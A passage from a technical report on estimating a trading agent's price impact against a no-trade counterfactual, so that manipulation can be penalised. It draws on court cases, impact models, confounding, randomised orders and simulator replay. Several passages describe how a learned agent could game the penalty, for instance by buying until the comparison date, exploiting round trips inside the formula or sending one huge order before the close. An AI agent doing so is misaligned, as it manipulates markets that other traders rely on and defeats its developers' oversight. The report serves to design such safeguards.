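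Comparing with selected past periods is more careful than using an average. The plaintiffs in a class action allege that the issuer of tether, a crypto asset meant to be worth one dollar, inflated the price of bitcoin by issuing unbacked units. *In re Tether and Bitfinex Crypto Asset Litigation* (Failla, 2026), the judge's opinion on class certification, describes how their economist tried to prove the effect. He took a 25-hour window around each issue of tether and looked for 25-hour windows without an issue in which bitcoin had followed a similar path for the first 12 hours. He then compared bitcoin's returns over the rest of each window.

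This assumes that two windows with similar beginnings would have had similar endings if nobody had issued any tether, which may not hold. If the issuer tends to create new units when customers are about to buy bitcoin, their demand would raise the price after an issue even if the issue had no effect. Matching the first 12 hours controls for earlier price movements, but not for what the issuer or its customers expected to happen next. Failla excluded part of the economist's testimony and certified the class in modified form.

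The last common substitute is a later price, taken after the agent's effect has had time to fade. Using it requires assuming that the effect is transient and that no news arrives in the meantime. A longer wait lets more of the effect fade but also leaves more time for news to arrive. In the regression example, even after adjusting for the market, the standard error after five days would be about 2.24.

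A later price has an advantage over the others, because using it would leave most of the informed buyer's purchase unpenalised. Most of that buyer's impact is permanent, so the gap between the close and the later price is small. But a manipulator whose impact lasts would be penalised just as little, and an agent can keep its impact from fading by buying until the comparison date.

### Measuring the incentive to distort

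Zhang found a way to estimate how far outside positions distort a settlement price without estimating the asset's value. In the auction behind the bidding formula given earlier, the settlement price is the one at which the traders' purchases and sales balance. The price depends on what everybody thinks the asset is worth and on how much of it they need. But those quantities are the same with and without the outside positions, so they cancel when one price is subtracted from the other. What remains is

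distortion = sum of (s × outside position) ÷ D

The sum runs over all traders. For each trader, s is the fraction κ/(κ + d) from the bidding formula. In a competitive market, this fraction is close to what Zhang calls the trader's capacity share. D is the total number of units by which traders reduce their demand when the price rises by one.

With s at one-twentieth, the manipulator in the stock example wants 50,000 extra shares. For each price rise of 1.00, other traders supply 250,000 more shares (10,000 per 0.04) and the manipulator wants 12,500 fewer, so D is 262,500. The distortion is 50,000 ÷ 262,500, or about 0.19. It is slightly below 0.20 because the manipulator buys a little less as the price rises. The distortion is the same whether the stock is worth 100 or 150.

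Under the same formula, a large volume of contracts need not distort the price, because for every trader who gains from a higher settlement price, another loses. If all the contract holders take part in the auction and have the same s, their effects on the price cancel exactly. The price is biased if the traders who respond most strongly to prices tend to be on the same side, and Zhang found signs of such a correlation in many US futures markets. Even without a lasting bias, positions that vary from one auction to the next make the settlement price noisier.

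Zhang applied the method to the auctions that set the London gold price, using actual bids. Even if the participants held contracts on five to ten times as much gold as they traded in the auction, manipulation would add only about 4 to 15 per cent to the variance of price changes between auctions. For the VIX, the volatility index that came under suspicion in 2018, the model predicts that manipulation causes about 22 times as much variance in the settlement value as true changes in volatility do. This is partly because the formula for the index uses options that hardly anyone trades on other days. Zhang proposed an alternative that would reduce the variance from manipulation by a factor of 140 and keep about 69 per cent of the index's sensitivity to real changes.

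Zhang devised a simpler index for regulators without bidding data, based on the volume of contracts, the volume of trade in the underlying asset and the largest trader's capacity share. As a rule of thumb, according to an account from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, a market may be vulnerable if its index exceeds 0.7. Under Zhang's assumptions, the share of the settlement price's variance that manipulation causes is at most about the square of the index, so an index of 0.7 implies a limit of about half. Gold, cattle and Brent crude oil gave little cause for concern, but a more obscure contract on the difference between two natural-gas prices gave more.

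The method relies on considerable assumptions. Many settlement prices are averages over a period of continuous trading, and Zhang describes the auction as a simplified stand-in for the ways administrators compute them. The traders in the model bid to maximise their payoff without fear of prosecution, which may help to explain the very large figure for the VIX. The method also estimates what traders in a given position would profit from doing, not what they actually did. If a developer used it alone to calculate a penalty, an agent with an outside position would receive the same penalty whether or not it manipulated the price.

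It may be most useful to a developer for setting limits on the agent's outside position before training starts. The firm knows that position exactly, and it can try to estimate how other traders would respond to the agent's orders, which requires estimating price impact but not fundamental value.

### What courts have managed with hindsight

Courts struggle to establish that a price was artificial, even though they judge trades years later with witnesses, internal messages and paid experts. In *CFTC v. Wilson*, the swap-futures case mentioned earlier, the agency accused the trading firm DRW and its founder, Don Wilson, of manipulating the settlement price. DRW began trading the contract in 2010 because Wilson believed it was too cheap compared with ordinary swaps, which banks and investors arrange privately. Hardly anyone else traded it. DRW built a position that gained from a higher settlement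 price and placed a large share of its bids in the period that determined that price, knowing the bids would raise it. It closed its positions in August 2011 for about $20 million.

DRW's bids were above the rate on ordinary swaps, the natural benchmark, but the future was worth more than a swap because it required daily cash payments as interest rates moved. When rates rose, a trader in DRW's position received cash and could invest it at the higher rate. When rates fell, the trader paid out cash but could borrow it at the lower rate. The judge, Richard Sullivan, found overwhelming grounds for thinking that the future's fair price was well above the swap rate and even above DRW's bids. On that view, DRW was moving the price towards fundamental value, and a penalty based on the swap rate would have punished it for doing so.

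Sullivan heard the case without a jury and dismissed it on 30 November 2018. The CFTC's expert had testified that the resulting prices did not reflect supply and demand, but Sullivan called this opinion "conclusory and circular". The CFTC had no credible evidence of what the contract was worth when DRW made its bids. Without that figure, it could say the bids distorted the price only by assuming they were not legitimate demand, which was the point in dispute. Sullivan rejected the argument from DRW's intent as a tautology that would stop anyone with an open position from bidding.

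An earlier ruling in the same case had suggested a way to avoid the question of value by considering whether the orders were genuine. According to *Court Clarifies Standard For CFTC Price-Based Manipulation Charge*, a note by the law firm Bracewell, the court held in 2016 that a jury could find the price artificial if DRW had not intended to trade on its bids. At trial, however, there was no credible evidence that DRW had made a bid it thought nobody could accept. This approach would also miss a manipulator that is willing to trade at a loss, like the one in the Michigan simulations.

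The CFTC's commissioners faced the same difficulty in 1987, when they reviewed a case against two Chicago traders, Edward Cox and George Frey. Cudahy (1991) sets out the facts in *Frey v. Commodity Futures Trading Com'n*, an appeal ruling on Frey's legal costs. On 19 May 1971, the last day of trading in that month's wheat future, other traders closed their positions until Cox and Frey held 97 per cent of the remaining contracts to buy. In the last ten seconds of trading, Frey sold most of the 2.1 million bushels he controlled for $1.70 a bushel, more than nine cents above the previous day's price. Over the following weeks he sold some actual wheat for substantially less.

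The prices before and after therefore both suggest that $1.70 was too high. The Commission nonetheless reversed a finding of guilt, holding that its staff had not proved either that the two men could influence the price or that the price was artificial. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the May contract was the last one on the previous year's crop, so a wheat shortage could raise its price sharply, and by June the new harvest was close.

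More elaborate statistics have not ended such arguments. In 2020 the trading company AOT sued Archer Daniels Midland (ADM). It alleged that ADM had sold cheap ethanol at an Illinois terminal during the 30 minutes that set a daily benchmark price, to profit from short positions that gained when the benchmark fell. AOT's expert, Shaun Ledgerwood of the Brattle Group, built a regression to estimate what the price would have been without the alleged conduct. The regression's inputs include corn futures, factory wages, electricity and gas prices, rail costs, Illinois storms, US ethanol stocks and Chinese tariffs (Neeley, 2026, *ADM Ethanol Lawsuit Nears Key Ruling*).

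ADM argues that the model finds suppressed prices almost all the time and assigns damages, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars in total, even to days without any suppression. This objection resembles the case of the idle agent above, which is penalised for the benchmark's errors. In May 2026, six years after AOT sued and with ADM's fifth attempt to exclude Ledgerwood pending, the court asked its neutral expert, Jeffrey Wooldridge, whether the model wrongly assumes that ADM alone moved prices and whether its price estimates are reliable. The court described itself as "by no means an expert in econometrics". Wooldridge has written two leading textbooks on the subject, according to DTN's *ADM* (2023).

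No US ruling of 2025 or 2026 appears to have depended on final proof that a price was artificial. The known decisions concern earlier stages, such as whether an expert may testify or whether traders may sue as a group. For example, *Class Certified In Suit Over Oil Market's Historic Price Crash* (Perera, 2025) reports that in June 2025 a judge in Chicago certified a class of traders who blame the firm Vega Capital London for the day when US oil futures first fell below zero. Even a negative price need not be artificial, since gas prices at the Waha hub have fallen below zero several times because of a lack of pipeline capacity.

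### When the designer writes in the value

Simulated markets avoid this problem because their designers set the fundamental value. To study spoofing, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built a market with one security, whose fundamental value changes over time according to a rule they chose. As in the Michigan settlement-price experiments, the background traders see that value with some error, but only some ignore the order book. The others use recent orders to estimate which prices are likely to attract a trade. The spoofer keeps large buy orders just below the best bid, where they suggest strong demand but are unlikely to trade.

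Wang and colleagues found that simple spoofing of this kind could push prices in the direction the spoofer wanted and reduce the total gains from trade. They could also compare the market price with the security's fundamental value at any moment. It would be natural to test a benchmark in such a market and then use it on a real exchange if it came close to the known value.

To see the flaw in that plan, suppose the designer sets the value at 100 and gives the traders observations whose errors average zero. Then suppose the designer sets the value at 90 instead and adds 10 to every error. Each trader sees the same numbers as before and submits the same orders, so the order book and all the prices are identical. Any measure calculated from market data gives the same answer in both versions, and it can't be right about the value in both. The usual simulation excludes the second version because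 its designer decided that the errors would average zero. Real traders can all be wrong in the same direction, sometimes for years. (The no-trade price would be the same in both versions.)

The same decision makes the substitutes look better than they are. After the simulated spoofer leaves, the traders keep receiving fresh observations of the fundamental value, which pull the price back towards it. A later price therefore works well as a benchmark, but only because the designer built in this pull. A regression fitted to simulated data also benefits because it can learn the rule that governs how the value changes. Testing a measure in the simulator is thus another joint test of the kind Fama described. Success shows that the measure works if real values and traders behave like the simulated ones, but checking the assumption about values would require the real fundamental value, which is unknown.

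A benchmark's failure is easier to interpret than its success. If it flags price changes caused by ordinary news as manipulation, even in a market where the traders' errors average out and the value changes by a fixed rule, a developer has little reason to expect it to do better on a real exchange.

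## Estimating the agent's own price impact from market data

The substitutes described so far borrow the no-trade price from another time or market, so whatever else moved that price ends up in the penalty. A developer can instead start from the agent's own orders, estimate how far they moved the price, and subtract that amount:

B = P − estimated impact

The measured gap, P − B, is then just the estimated impact. An idle agent, which was penalised for the stock's ordinary movements under the market regression, now receives no penalty. The observed price cancels out of the calculation, so the penalty is in effect set by the agent's orders, and its errors are systematic.

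### Formulas for price impact

Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published one of the most widely used formulas in 1999 and 2000. In the version given in *Robust Strategies for Optimal Order Execution in the Almgren-Chriss Framework* (2012), a trader who is buying pays

unaffected price + η × speed of buying + g × shares bought so far

The unaffected price is the no-trade price. The middle term is temporary impact, which makes the current order more expensive and then disappears. *An overall view of key problems in algorithmic trading and recent progress* (2020) explains that it changes what the trader pays but not the market price. Temporary impact is therefore never part of the gap. The last term is permanent impact, where g is the lasting price rise per share. The stock in the earlier example follows this formula with g at 0.000004, so buying 50,000 shares raises the close by 0.20, whether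 the agent buys them at 10:00 or at 15:59.

In the propagator model, timing matters, because each order's effect changes with its age:

price now = starting price + sum of (G(age) × sign) over earlier orders + noise

The sign is +1 for a buy order and −1 for a sell order. G, the propagator, is the price effect that remains when an order reaches a given age. Summing over only the agent's orders gives the agent's estimated impact. If G halves every hour, a purchase at 15:00 that raises the price by 0.20 still adds 0.10 at the 16:00 close, while the same purchase at 10:00 adds only 0.003 at the close.

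The effect of an order's size is better established than the effect of its age. Large traders split a big order into many small ones, and researchers call the whole series a metaorder. Its average impact, from just before the first piece to just after the last, roughly follows a square-root law:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the number the whole market trades in a day, σ is the typical daily price movement, and Y is a constant. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, puts Y at about 0.5 for US stocks. The stock in the example typically moves by 1.56 a day. If 760,000 of its shares change hands daily, buying 50,000 moves the price by

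0.5 × 1.56 × √(50,000 ÷ 760,000) ≈ 0.20

This matches the linear formula only at this size. Buying half as many shares moves the price by 0.14, where the linear formula gives 0.10, and buying 7,600 shares, or 1 per cent of the daily volume, moves it by 0.08, where the formula gives 0.03. A developer who fitted a straight line to large orders would set the penalty for an order that small at less than half of what it should be.

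The best evidence that price impact grows with the square root of order size comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* They used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over almost eight years. They estimated the exponent separately for each of 2,299 stock samples, and the average was 0.489. The same procedure also gave 0.489 on prices simulated with an exponent of exactly 0.5, so the small shortfall probably comes from the procedure.

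Estimates of Y vary much more. The average in the Tokyo data was 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across individual traders. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimates Y at 0.69 from 178 days of trading in Apple shares, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. Some of the spread may reflect different ways of measuring volatility and of piecing metaorders together from trading records. In the example, these four values would put the impact of the same 50,000 shares between 0.14 and 0.60. The penalty depends on both the shape of the impact curve and its height, which is much less certain.

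The square-root law also stops at the end of the metaorder. Bouchaud argues that most of this impact later fades and leaves a smaller permanent part that is proportional to size. For an agent that finishes buying at noon, the developer therefore needs to know how much of the impact survives until the close. (Some combinations of size and decay also let an agent profit from round trips inside the formula, which is a separate danger.)

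### Whether impact fades

Researchers usually infer the propagator from records of trades and prices. Because traders split their metaorders, more buy orders tend to follow a buy order for a long time. The average price change after an order therefore also includes the effects of later orders. To separate the effect of each order from those of later orders, researchers usually solve a set of equations using the measured correlation between the signs of earlier and later orders and the measured average price change after an order.

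The propagators this procedure produces fade. Fujiwara, Sato and Kanazawa (2026) proved in *Is price-impact decay statistically identifiable by propagator estimation?* that this is not evidence that real impact fades, though economists and physicists have often treated it as such. They assumed that the correlation between order signs falls as τ^(−a), where τ is the number of trades between them and a is between 0 and 1. They also assumed that the average squared price change grows in proportion to time, as it does for real prices. Under these assumptions, the fitted propagator must shrink to zero. Under a mild further condition, it shrinks as τ^(−(1 − a)/2), a rate that depends only on the order signs.

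In the simulated market used to check the theorem, each metaorder moves the price by the square root of its size and the effect never fades. The fitted propagator still faded, at the predicted rate. More data would not help, because the result holds even with an infinite amount.

When a is 0.5, the fitted effect falls by about two-thirds between 100 and 10,000 trades after an order. If the true impact were permanent, the penalty would cover about a third of the effect that a manipulator's morning purchases had on the closing price. The procedure estimates impact correctly in a market that follows the propagator model, but the developer can't tell from the fitted decay whether the market follows it.

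### News that moves both the orders and the price

Even if impact is linear and permanent, so that the developer needs only one number, ordinary data may give the wrong one. The obvious method is to regress price changes on the agent's order flow, meaning its purchases minus its sales. Suppose the true relationships are

price change = λ × order flow + γ × news + noise

order flow = w × news + other trades

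Here λ is the price impact the developer wants to estimate. The developer cannot see the news, but the agent has partly predicted it. The news moves the price directly with strength γ and makes the agent trade with strength w. The noise and the other trades are independent of the news and of each other.

The slope of a regression is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the explanatory one. Order flow has a covariance of λ × Var(order flow) with the first term of the price equation, γ × w × Var(news) with the second, and zero with the noise. Dividing by Var(order flow) gives

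slope = λ + γ × w × Var(news) ÷ Var(order flow)

If every coefficient is 1 and the news and the other trades each have a variance of 1, order flow, as their sum, has a variance of 2. The estimated slope is then 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, although the true value is 1. Because of this confounding, rises that the agent merely predicted count as its impact, as with the pre-trade price. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

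An overestimate of this size gives the informed buyer that moved the close by 0.20 a measured gap of 0.30. At the earlier rate of 1,000,000 per unit of gap, its penalty is 300,000 instead of 200,000. The agent's penalty is also inflated on purchases unrelated to news, such as hedges.

The slope can also understate the agent's impact. An agent that sells when good news lifts the price has a negative w. With w at −1 and everything else unchanged, the slope is 0.5, so the agent is penalised for only half of its impact. The value of w also changes as the agent learns. If training raised it from 1 to 3, the slope would fall from 1.5 to 1.3, even though the market's response to an order had not changed. An estimate from last month's trading may therefore be wrong for this month's policy.

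Agents also react to prices. If an agent buys whenever the price dips, its purchases will coincide with falling prices, which hides some of its impact. *Returns and Order Flow Imbalances* (2025) cites earlier work by Deuskar and Johnson showing that estimates of impact are biased if they ignore that trades and prices affect each other.

A firm that knows why it traded can correct for some of this. Capital Fund Management (CFM), the hedge fund where Bouchaud works, records the strength of the signal behind each trade and can include it in the regression. This is harder with a learned policy, because the reasons for its trades are spread through a neural network. The developer could include everything the agent observed, but if the policy always takes the same action after the same observation, the orders have no remaining variation from which to estimate λ.

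Researchers at the fund CFM found that confounding matters little just after a trade and more later. In *The short-term price impact of trades is universal*, Tóth, Eisler and Bouchaud (2017) compared CFM's trades in 98 US stocks with everybody else's. On average, the price kept drifting in the direction of the trade after CFM's trades, unlike after other trades. But once they allowed for the surrounding orders and for information that emerged gradually, CFM's propagator was close to the market's. The 
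effect of CFM's information appeared only after hundreds of trades. These stocks averaged about 10,500 trades a day, so a few hundred took roughly ten to twenty minutes. A penalty based on the price a minute after an order might therefore avoid most of the bias, but one based on the daily close would not.

Tóth and colleagues also found that other traders copied the fund's orders for about two trades and then traded against them for at least the next hundred. Those reactions would not have happened without the fund, so they belong in the true gap. A developer who adds up only the direct effects of the agent's own orders leaves these reactions out.

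Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, make a stronger case that information has little to do with impact. They randomly reassigned the trader identities attached to orders on the Tokyo exchange. The artificial metaorders they built from the reassigned orders followed the same square-root curve as real ones. They conclude that impact is essentially mechanical, since orders are anonymous. Bouchaud reports that random trades the fund CFM made in 2010 and 2011 had the same short-term impact as its ordinary trades, though CFM has not published the experiment.

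Reshuffling produced a well-behaved impact curve for fictitious traders, so a developer can't treat a good fit to the curve as proof of how a particular trader affected the price. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) raises a related doubt about a recent derivation of the law from the random movement of prices. The derivation doesn't determine whether a buy order pushes the price up or down.

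### A model trained on invented markets

Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, tried to correct for hidden news without observing it. They invented a market with the same structure as the equations above, but running in continuous time. Hidden informed flow U, visible order flow A and price Y change according to

dU = −θ₁U dt + shock

dA = (−θ₂A + wU) dt + shock

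dY = (−θ₃Y + λA + γU) dt + shock

The θ terms pull each quantity back towards zero. As before, λ is the true impact, and the hidden flow affects the price directly through γ and indirectly through the visible orders.

In their tests, the hidden flow accounted for 70 per cent of the variance in orders, and γ ranged from 0 to 2. The ordinary regression's estimate rose linearly with γ, with a slope within 2 per cent of the one they had derived. The estimate was about 68 per cent too high at γ = 2 and about 43 per cent too low at γ = 0, where there was no confounding. It was too low because the price in this market responds slowly, so orders that keep changing direction never show the full effect of sustained buying. The two errors partly cancel at intermediate values of γ, so a developer could get a plausible estimate even though both errors are present.

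Thumm and Chen's alternative is a neural network with 4.2 million parameters, trained on many simulated markets with different values of λ, γ and other market settings. It takes a stretch of market history and a description of an order, and outputs a range of prices that might follow. They got the correct answers for training by running each market with and without the order under the same random shocks (shared-noise replay). They also trained an ablated twin, an identical network with the five inputs that describe the order set to zero. The difference between the two networks' predictions shows how much the first one responds to the order.

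In the invented market, the twin's predictions were no more accurate than the average price before the order. The full model's average error stayed between −0.23 and +0.16 in the market's price units. When γ was 1 or more, the full model beat every method that a real trader could use. When confounding was weak, a fitted propagator and the square-root law did as well as the full model or better.

Thumm and Chen then applied the network, without retraining, to ABIDES, a simulated exchange with many interacting traders. They added an agent that accounted for about 25 to 40 per cent of trading over 15 minutes, and reran each simulation without its orders. Over 1,000 held-out runs, the predicted impact was +0.38 standard deviations of the price before the order, and the measured impact was +0.28. The 95 per cent range for the measured impact, 0.05 to 0.50, includes the prediction but is wide.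 A penalty requires an estimate of impact in each episode, but the correlation between predicted and actual impact in single runs was only 0.11. Thumm and Chen attribute this to noise, which would limit even a perfect prediction to a correlation between 0.1 and 0.2.

In real markets, they found 2,278 sudden one-sided bursts of orders in three cryptocurrencies and 3,802 in 50 Nasdaq stocks, all between April and August 2026. The table gives each method's prediction minus the ablated twin's, in the same units.

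| Method | ABIDES | Bitcoin | Ether | Solana | Nasdaq stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 0.38 | 1.42 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Square-root law | 0.42 | 1.86 | 2.11 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| Fitted propagator | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Almgren-Chriss regression | −0.02 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Measured impact | 0.28 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Thumm and Chen had no measured impact, so they could compare the predictions only with the prices that followed. For Bitcoin, the model's prediction fell short of the actual price by 0.84 on average, and the square-root law's by 0.41. The square-root law was also closer for the other two cryptocurrencies. The model overshot by 0.48 on the Nasdaq stocks. Even a perfect match would not have shown that the predicted impact was correct, because the prices after a burst also reflect whatever caused it.

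In a placebo test, Thumm and Chen described made-up orders to the model at quiet moments. It predicted price moves that did not happen, with an average error of 1.35 standard deviations. A firm knows which orders its agent sent, so it would not give the model made-up ones, but the model evidently gives a confident answer for any order. Its stated ranges were also too narrow outside the invented market. Its 80 per cent ranges contained the outcome 32 per cent of the time in ABIDES and about half the time in real markets. Thumm and Chen corrected this in ABIDES by making the ranges about four times wider, using runs where they knew the counterfactual.

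The first network also gave almost the same response however long the order lasted. A second version, which processes the order step by step, captured the effect of duration much better, but the scale of its estimates was off by a different factor in each market. To correct for that factor, a developer needs some known impacts, which the model was supposed to estimate.

Thumm and Chen acknowledge that the data cannot determine the effect of an order if the informed flow is hidden and there is no instrument, meaning something that changes the orders and has no other connection to the price. The network then relies on its prior, which consists of the assumptions built into the invented markets and, in their words, "supplies exactly what the data cannot". When they added sudden jumps to the hidden flow in training, the network still fitted its invented markets well, but the price response it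 estimated for orders outside those markets shrank by a factor of three to eight. A developer who used such a model would be setting the penalty largely by choosing which markets to invent.

### Randomising some of the orders

The firm that owns the agent can create an instrument, because it controls the orders. Suppose it adds a random quantity r to the order flow, decided by a computer's equivalent of a coin toss. The toss has no connection with the news, so

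λ = Cov(r, price change) ÷ Cov(r, order flow)

With every coefficient at 1, this gives 1 instead of 1.5, and the developer never has to know what the news was.

The firm can experiment with orders it already intends to send. It can choose at random whether an order of 5,000 shares goes out now or half an hour later, then compare the average price changes after each choice, measured before the delayed orders go in. Many learned policies already pick their actions partly at random, and the developer can record the probabilities. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) sets out methods for such experiments that allow the probabilities to depend on past events but not future ones.

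Random timing also helps in estimating how price impact decays. If each order's direction is random as well, it doesn't predict the agent's later orders, so the average price path after an order directly shows that order's effect, including other traders' reactions.

The main drawback of the experiment is the number of orders it requires. An order of 5,000 shares moves the example stock by 0.02 under the linear formula, while the stock typically moves by 0.08 in a minute for other reasons. With half the orders delayed, it takes about 240 orders for an effect of 0.02 to reach 1.96 standard errors one minute after the order. At 13 orders a day, that is less than a month. Half an hour after the order, the variance of the ordinary movement is 30 times as large, so the experiment needs about 7,200 orders and more than two years. Experiments are therefore practical for measuring the early effect,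 but for most of the day they become impractical and confounding grows.

An experiment by the hedge fund AHL shows how noisy such data are. In 2016 AHL randomly assigned 2,271 orders in ten stock-index futures markets to be executed by either a human trader or an algorithm. Bojinov and Shephard found a clear difference in trading costs in only two of the ten markets. When they pooled all ten, the difference was about 0.011 percentage points. AHL did not randomly withhold any orders, so the experiment could not measure what prices would have been without them.

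Randomising also costs money on each order, because delaying an informed agent's purchase gives up part of the rise it predicted, and extra random trades incur fees. *Getting More for Less* (Webster and Westray, 2025) proposes a method that needs fewer randomised trades. It fits the impact model to all the firm's trades, despite their bias, and uses a small randomised sample to decide how strongly to shrink the coefficients. According to *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, the method worked on simulated orders but had not yet been tried in live trading. Shrinking the coefficients towards zero suits an informed agent, whose estimated impact is too high, but would worsen the estimate for an agent that trades against the news, whose estimated impact is already too low.

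Setting the penalty too high can also limit the data needed to correct it, because the agent will trade less and its developer will take longer to discover the error. *Adaptive Execution* (2012), which describes an algorithm that learns impact while it trades, favours estimates that err on the low side because they encourage the trader to keep exploring.

The firm learns an average impact for the kinds of order it randomised. AHL, for instance, randomised only orders between fixed size limits. If an agent learned to send one very large order just before the close, that order would fall outside any such range, and the developer would again have to rely on a formula. *Microstructure Modes* (2024) describes the same weakness in models fitted to ordinary market data. If the added orders are unlike those of typical participants, the model can't fully separate the market's response from other traders'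 own strategies. An average also doesn't give the no-trade price on a particular day, when the order book may have been unusually thin. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) treats that as a separate problem, which requires comparing prices with and without the orders under the same market conditions.

Randomising the agent's orders also fails to capture how other traders change prices because they expect it to trade. Suppose dealers notice that the agent buys nearly every afternoon, and raise their afternoon prices by 0.05 in advance. They do this before the coin toss that decides whether it buys, so the price is 0.05 higher either way. The price is 100.25 when the agent buys and 100.05 when it doesn't, so the experiment gives an estimated impact of 0.20. Had the agent never traded the stock, the price would have been 100.00, so the true difference is 0.25. Bojinov and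 Shephard point out that an experiment on a single market follows only one of the possible histories. It can estimate the effect of the latest choice given everything that came before, which corresponds to the stepwise baseline. Comparing a market where the agent always trades with one where it never does requires much stronger assumptions.

Randomising across whole markets avoids this problem if there are enough markets. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, mostly without real money. In each market they either made a bet that moved the price up or down by 5 percentage points or did nothing. The bets carried no information, and other traders partly reversed them, fastest in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days.

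A trading firm has far fewer than 817 unconnected markets. It would have to keep its agent out of randomly chosen stocks for months, until other traders stopped expecting it there, and forgo the profit from trading them. The agent's trades in the remaining stocks could still move the prices of those it avoided, because investors compare prices across stocks.

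## Rebuilding the no-trade price path by simulation

To get the no-trade price for a specific day rather than an average impact, a developer can try to rerun that day without the agent and compare the two price paths.

### Deleting the agent's orders from the record

Exchanges keep a record of every order and cancellation. The simplest way to rerun the market without the agent is to delete its orders from this record and feed the rest through a program that matches orders as the exchange would. But many of the remaining orders were reactions to the ones deleted.

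In the earlier order book, the best bid is 50.00 and sellers offer 100 shares at 50.01, 200 at 50.02 and 500 at 50.05. The agent buys 400 shares, which leaves 400 on offer at 50.05. Another trader takes this as a sign of good news and bids 50.04 for 300 shares. No seller accepts, so the bid stays in the book and the midpoint is 50.045. Without the agent, the other trader would not have bid, and the midpoint would have stayed at 50.005. If the developer reruns the market with only the agent's order deleted, the other trader's bid still arrives and buys the 300 shares offered at 50.01 and 50.02. The midpoint in the rerun is then 50.025, so the measured gap is 0.02, half the true gap of 0.04.

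This error is systematic, because the rerun misses any effect the agent had through other traders' decisions. Spoofing works mainly through those decisions. If a spoofing order never trades, deleting it leaves every recorded trade as it was, so a settlement price computed from those trades doesn't change and the measured gap is zero.

Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, met the same problem when they added orders to a record instead of removing them. When they inserted a market order (an order to trade at once at the best available price) twice the size of the best offer, the midpoint jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. The recorded orders came from people who had never seen the extra one, so they pulled the price back. The team then placed a large order in a simulated market with 100 zero-intelligence traders, who could respond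 to it, and the price settled at a new level. The order had changed some traders' holdings, and therefore how much they valued further shares, as well as the quotes that later arrivals could accept. The team admits that nobody can be certain which result is more realistic, though the second agrees better with existing models of price impact.

### Running a simulated market twice

In an agent-based simulator, a separate program plays each trader, so the other traders can respond when the agent's orders disappear. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019), in *ABIDES*, describe how the simulator of that name lets researchers rerun a market with a single change. The traders' decisions depend partly on random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. Shared-noise replay uses this in four steps:

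1. Choose a master seed, from which the simulator produces a separate seed for each trader.
2. Run the market with the agent and record the price.
3. Run it again from the same master seed, with the agent present but its orders withheld.
4. Subtract the second price from the first at each moment.

In the second run, each trader uses the same random numbers as in the first, so it behaves differently only if the agent's orders had affected what it saw.

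Suppose a price starts at 100.00. Each minute, other traders bring it halfway back to 100.00 and a random shock moves it. The agent buys 10,000 shares in each of the first two minutes, adding 0.04 to the price each time, and then stops. The table compares this run with two runs in which the agent sends no orders.

| Minute | Price with the agent | Price without it, same shocks | Difference | Price without it, new shocks | Difference |
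|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.10 | 100.06 | 0.04 | 99.98 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 100.00 | 99.94 | 0.06 | 100.04 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 100.04 | 100.01 | 0.03 | 99.96 | 0.08 |

The shared shocks of +0.06, −0.09 and +0.04 move both paths equally, so the first difference contains only the agent's effect. Half of the first 0.04 remains in the second minute, when the second purchase adds another 0.04. The new shocks of −0.02, +0.05 and −0.06 make it look as if the agent's purchases lowered the price in the second minute.

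Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, a paper about disease simulations, give the general formula:

variance of the difference = variance with the agent + variance without it − 2 × covariance

If two runs have unrelated shocks, their closing prices have a covariance of zero. For the stock that typically moves by 1.56 a day, the difference between those prices would have a standard deviation of 1.56 × √2 ≈ 2.21, and an effect of 0.20 would need about 470 pairs of runs to reach 1.96 standard errors. If shared shocks gave the two closing prices a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation would be 0.22 and five pairs would be enough. With shared random numbers, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, needed less than a tenth as many runs in some of their disease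 models.

Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same shocks. If all the traders draw from one sequence and the agent's order causes one extra draw, every later trader gets a number that would have gone to another draw. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that does nothing. Checking whether it protected each person uses up random numbers, so the simulated epidemic still takes a different course. ABIDES avoids most of this by giving each trader its own sequence, but if the agent causes a trader to make an extra decision, the rest of that trader's numbers can still shift. The remedy in the disease paper is to compute each number from the seed and a label for the event that needs it, such as "trader 17's fourth order". A developer can check for the fault by adding an agent that draws random numbers but never sends an order, which should leave every price unchanged.

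For an agent that trains in a simulator, the second run gives the exact no-trade price of the simulated market. Trading on a real exchange can't be rerun from a known seed, so a simulation can only estimate the no-trade price there.

### Reconstructing the randomness of a real day

*Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* offers a substitute for the seed. Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi, Rosenbaum and Szymanski define impact as the observed price minus the no-trade price under the same random market conditions, and work out how much can be inferred about those conditions from the record.

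The simulation models the order book as a set of point processes, which are random sequences of events in time. Each side of the book has three, for new limit orders, cancellations and market orders. The rate of each kind of event can change from moment to moment. For instance, new limit orders arrive more slowly when the queue of waiting orders is already long.

One way to generate such events is to scatter candidates at random over time and give each a random height. A candidate becomes an event if its height is below the current rate. The candidates are the market's source of randomness, and the agent cannot alter them. It can alter only the queue, which in turn affects the rate, so a candidate slightly above the rate in one market may be below it in the other and become an event there.

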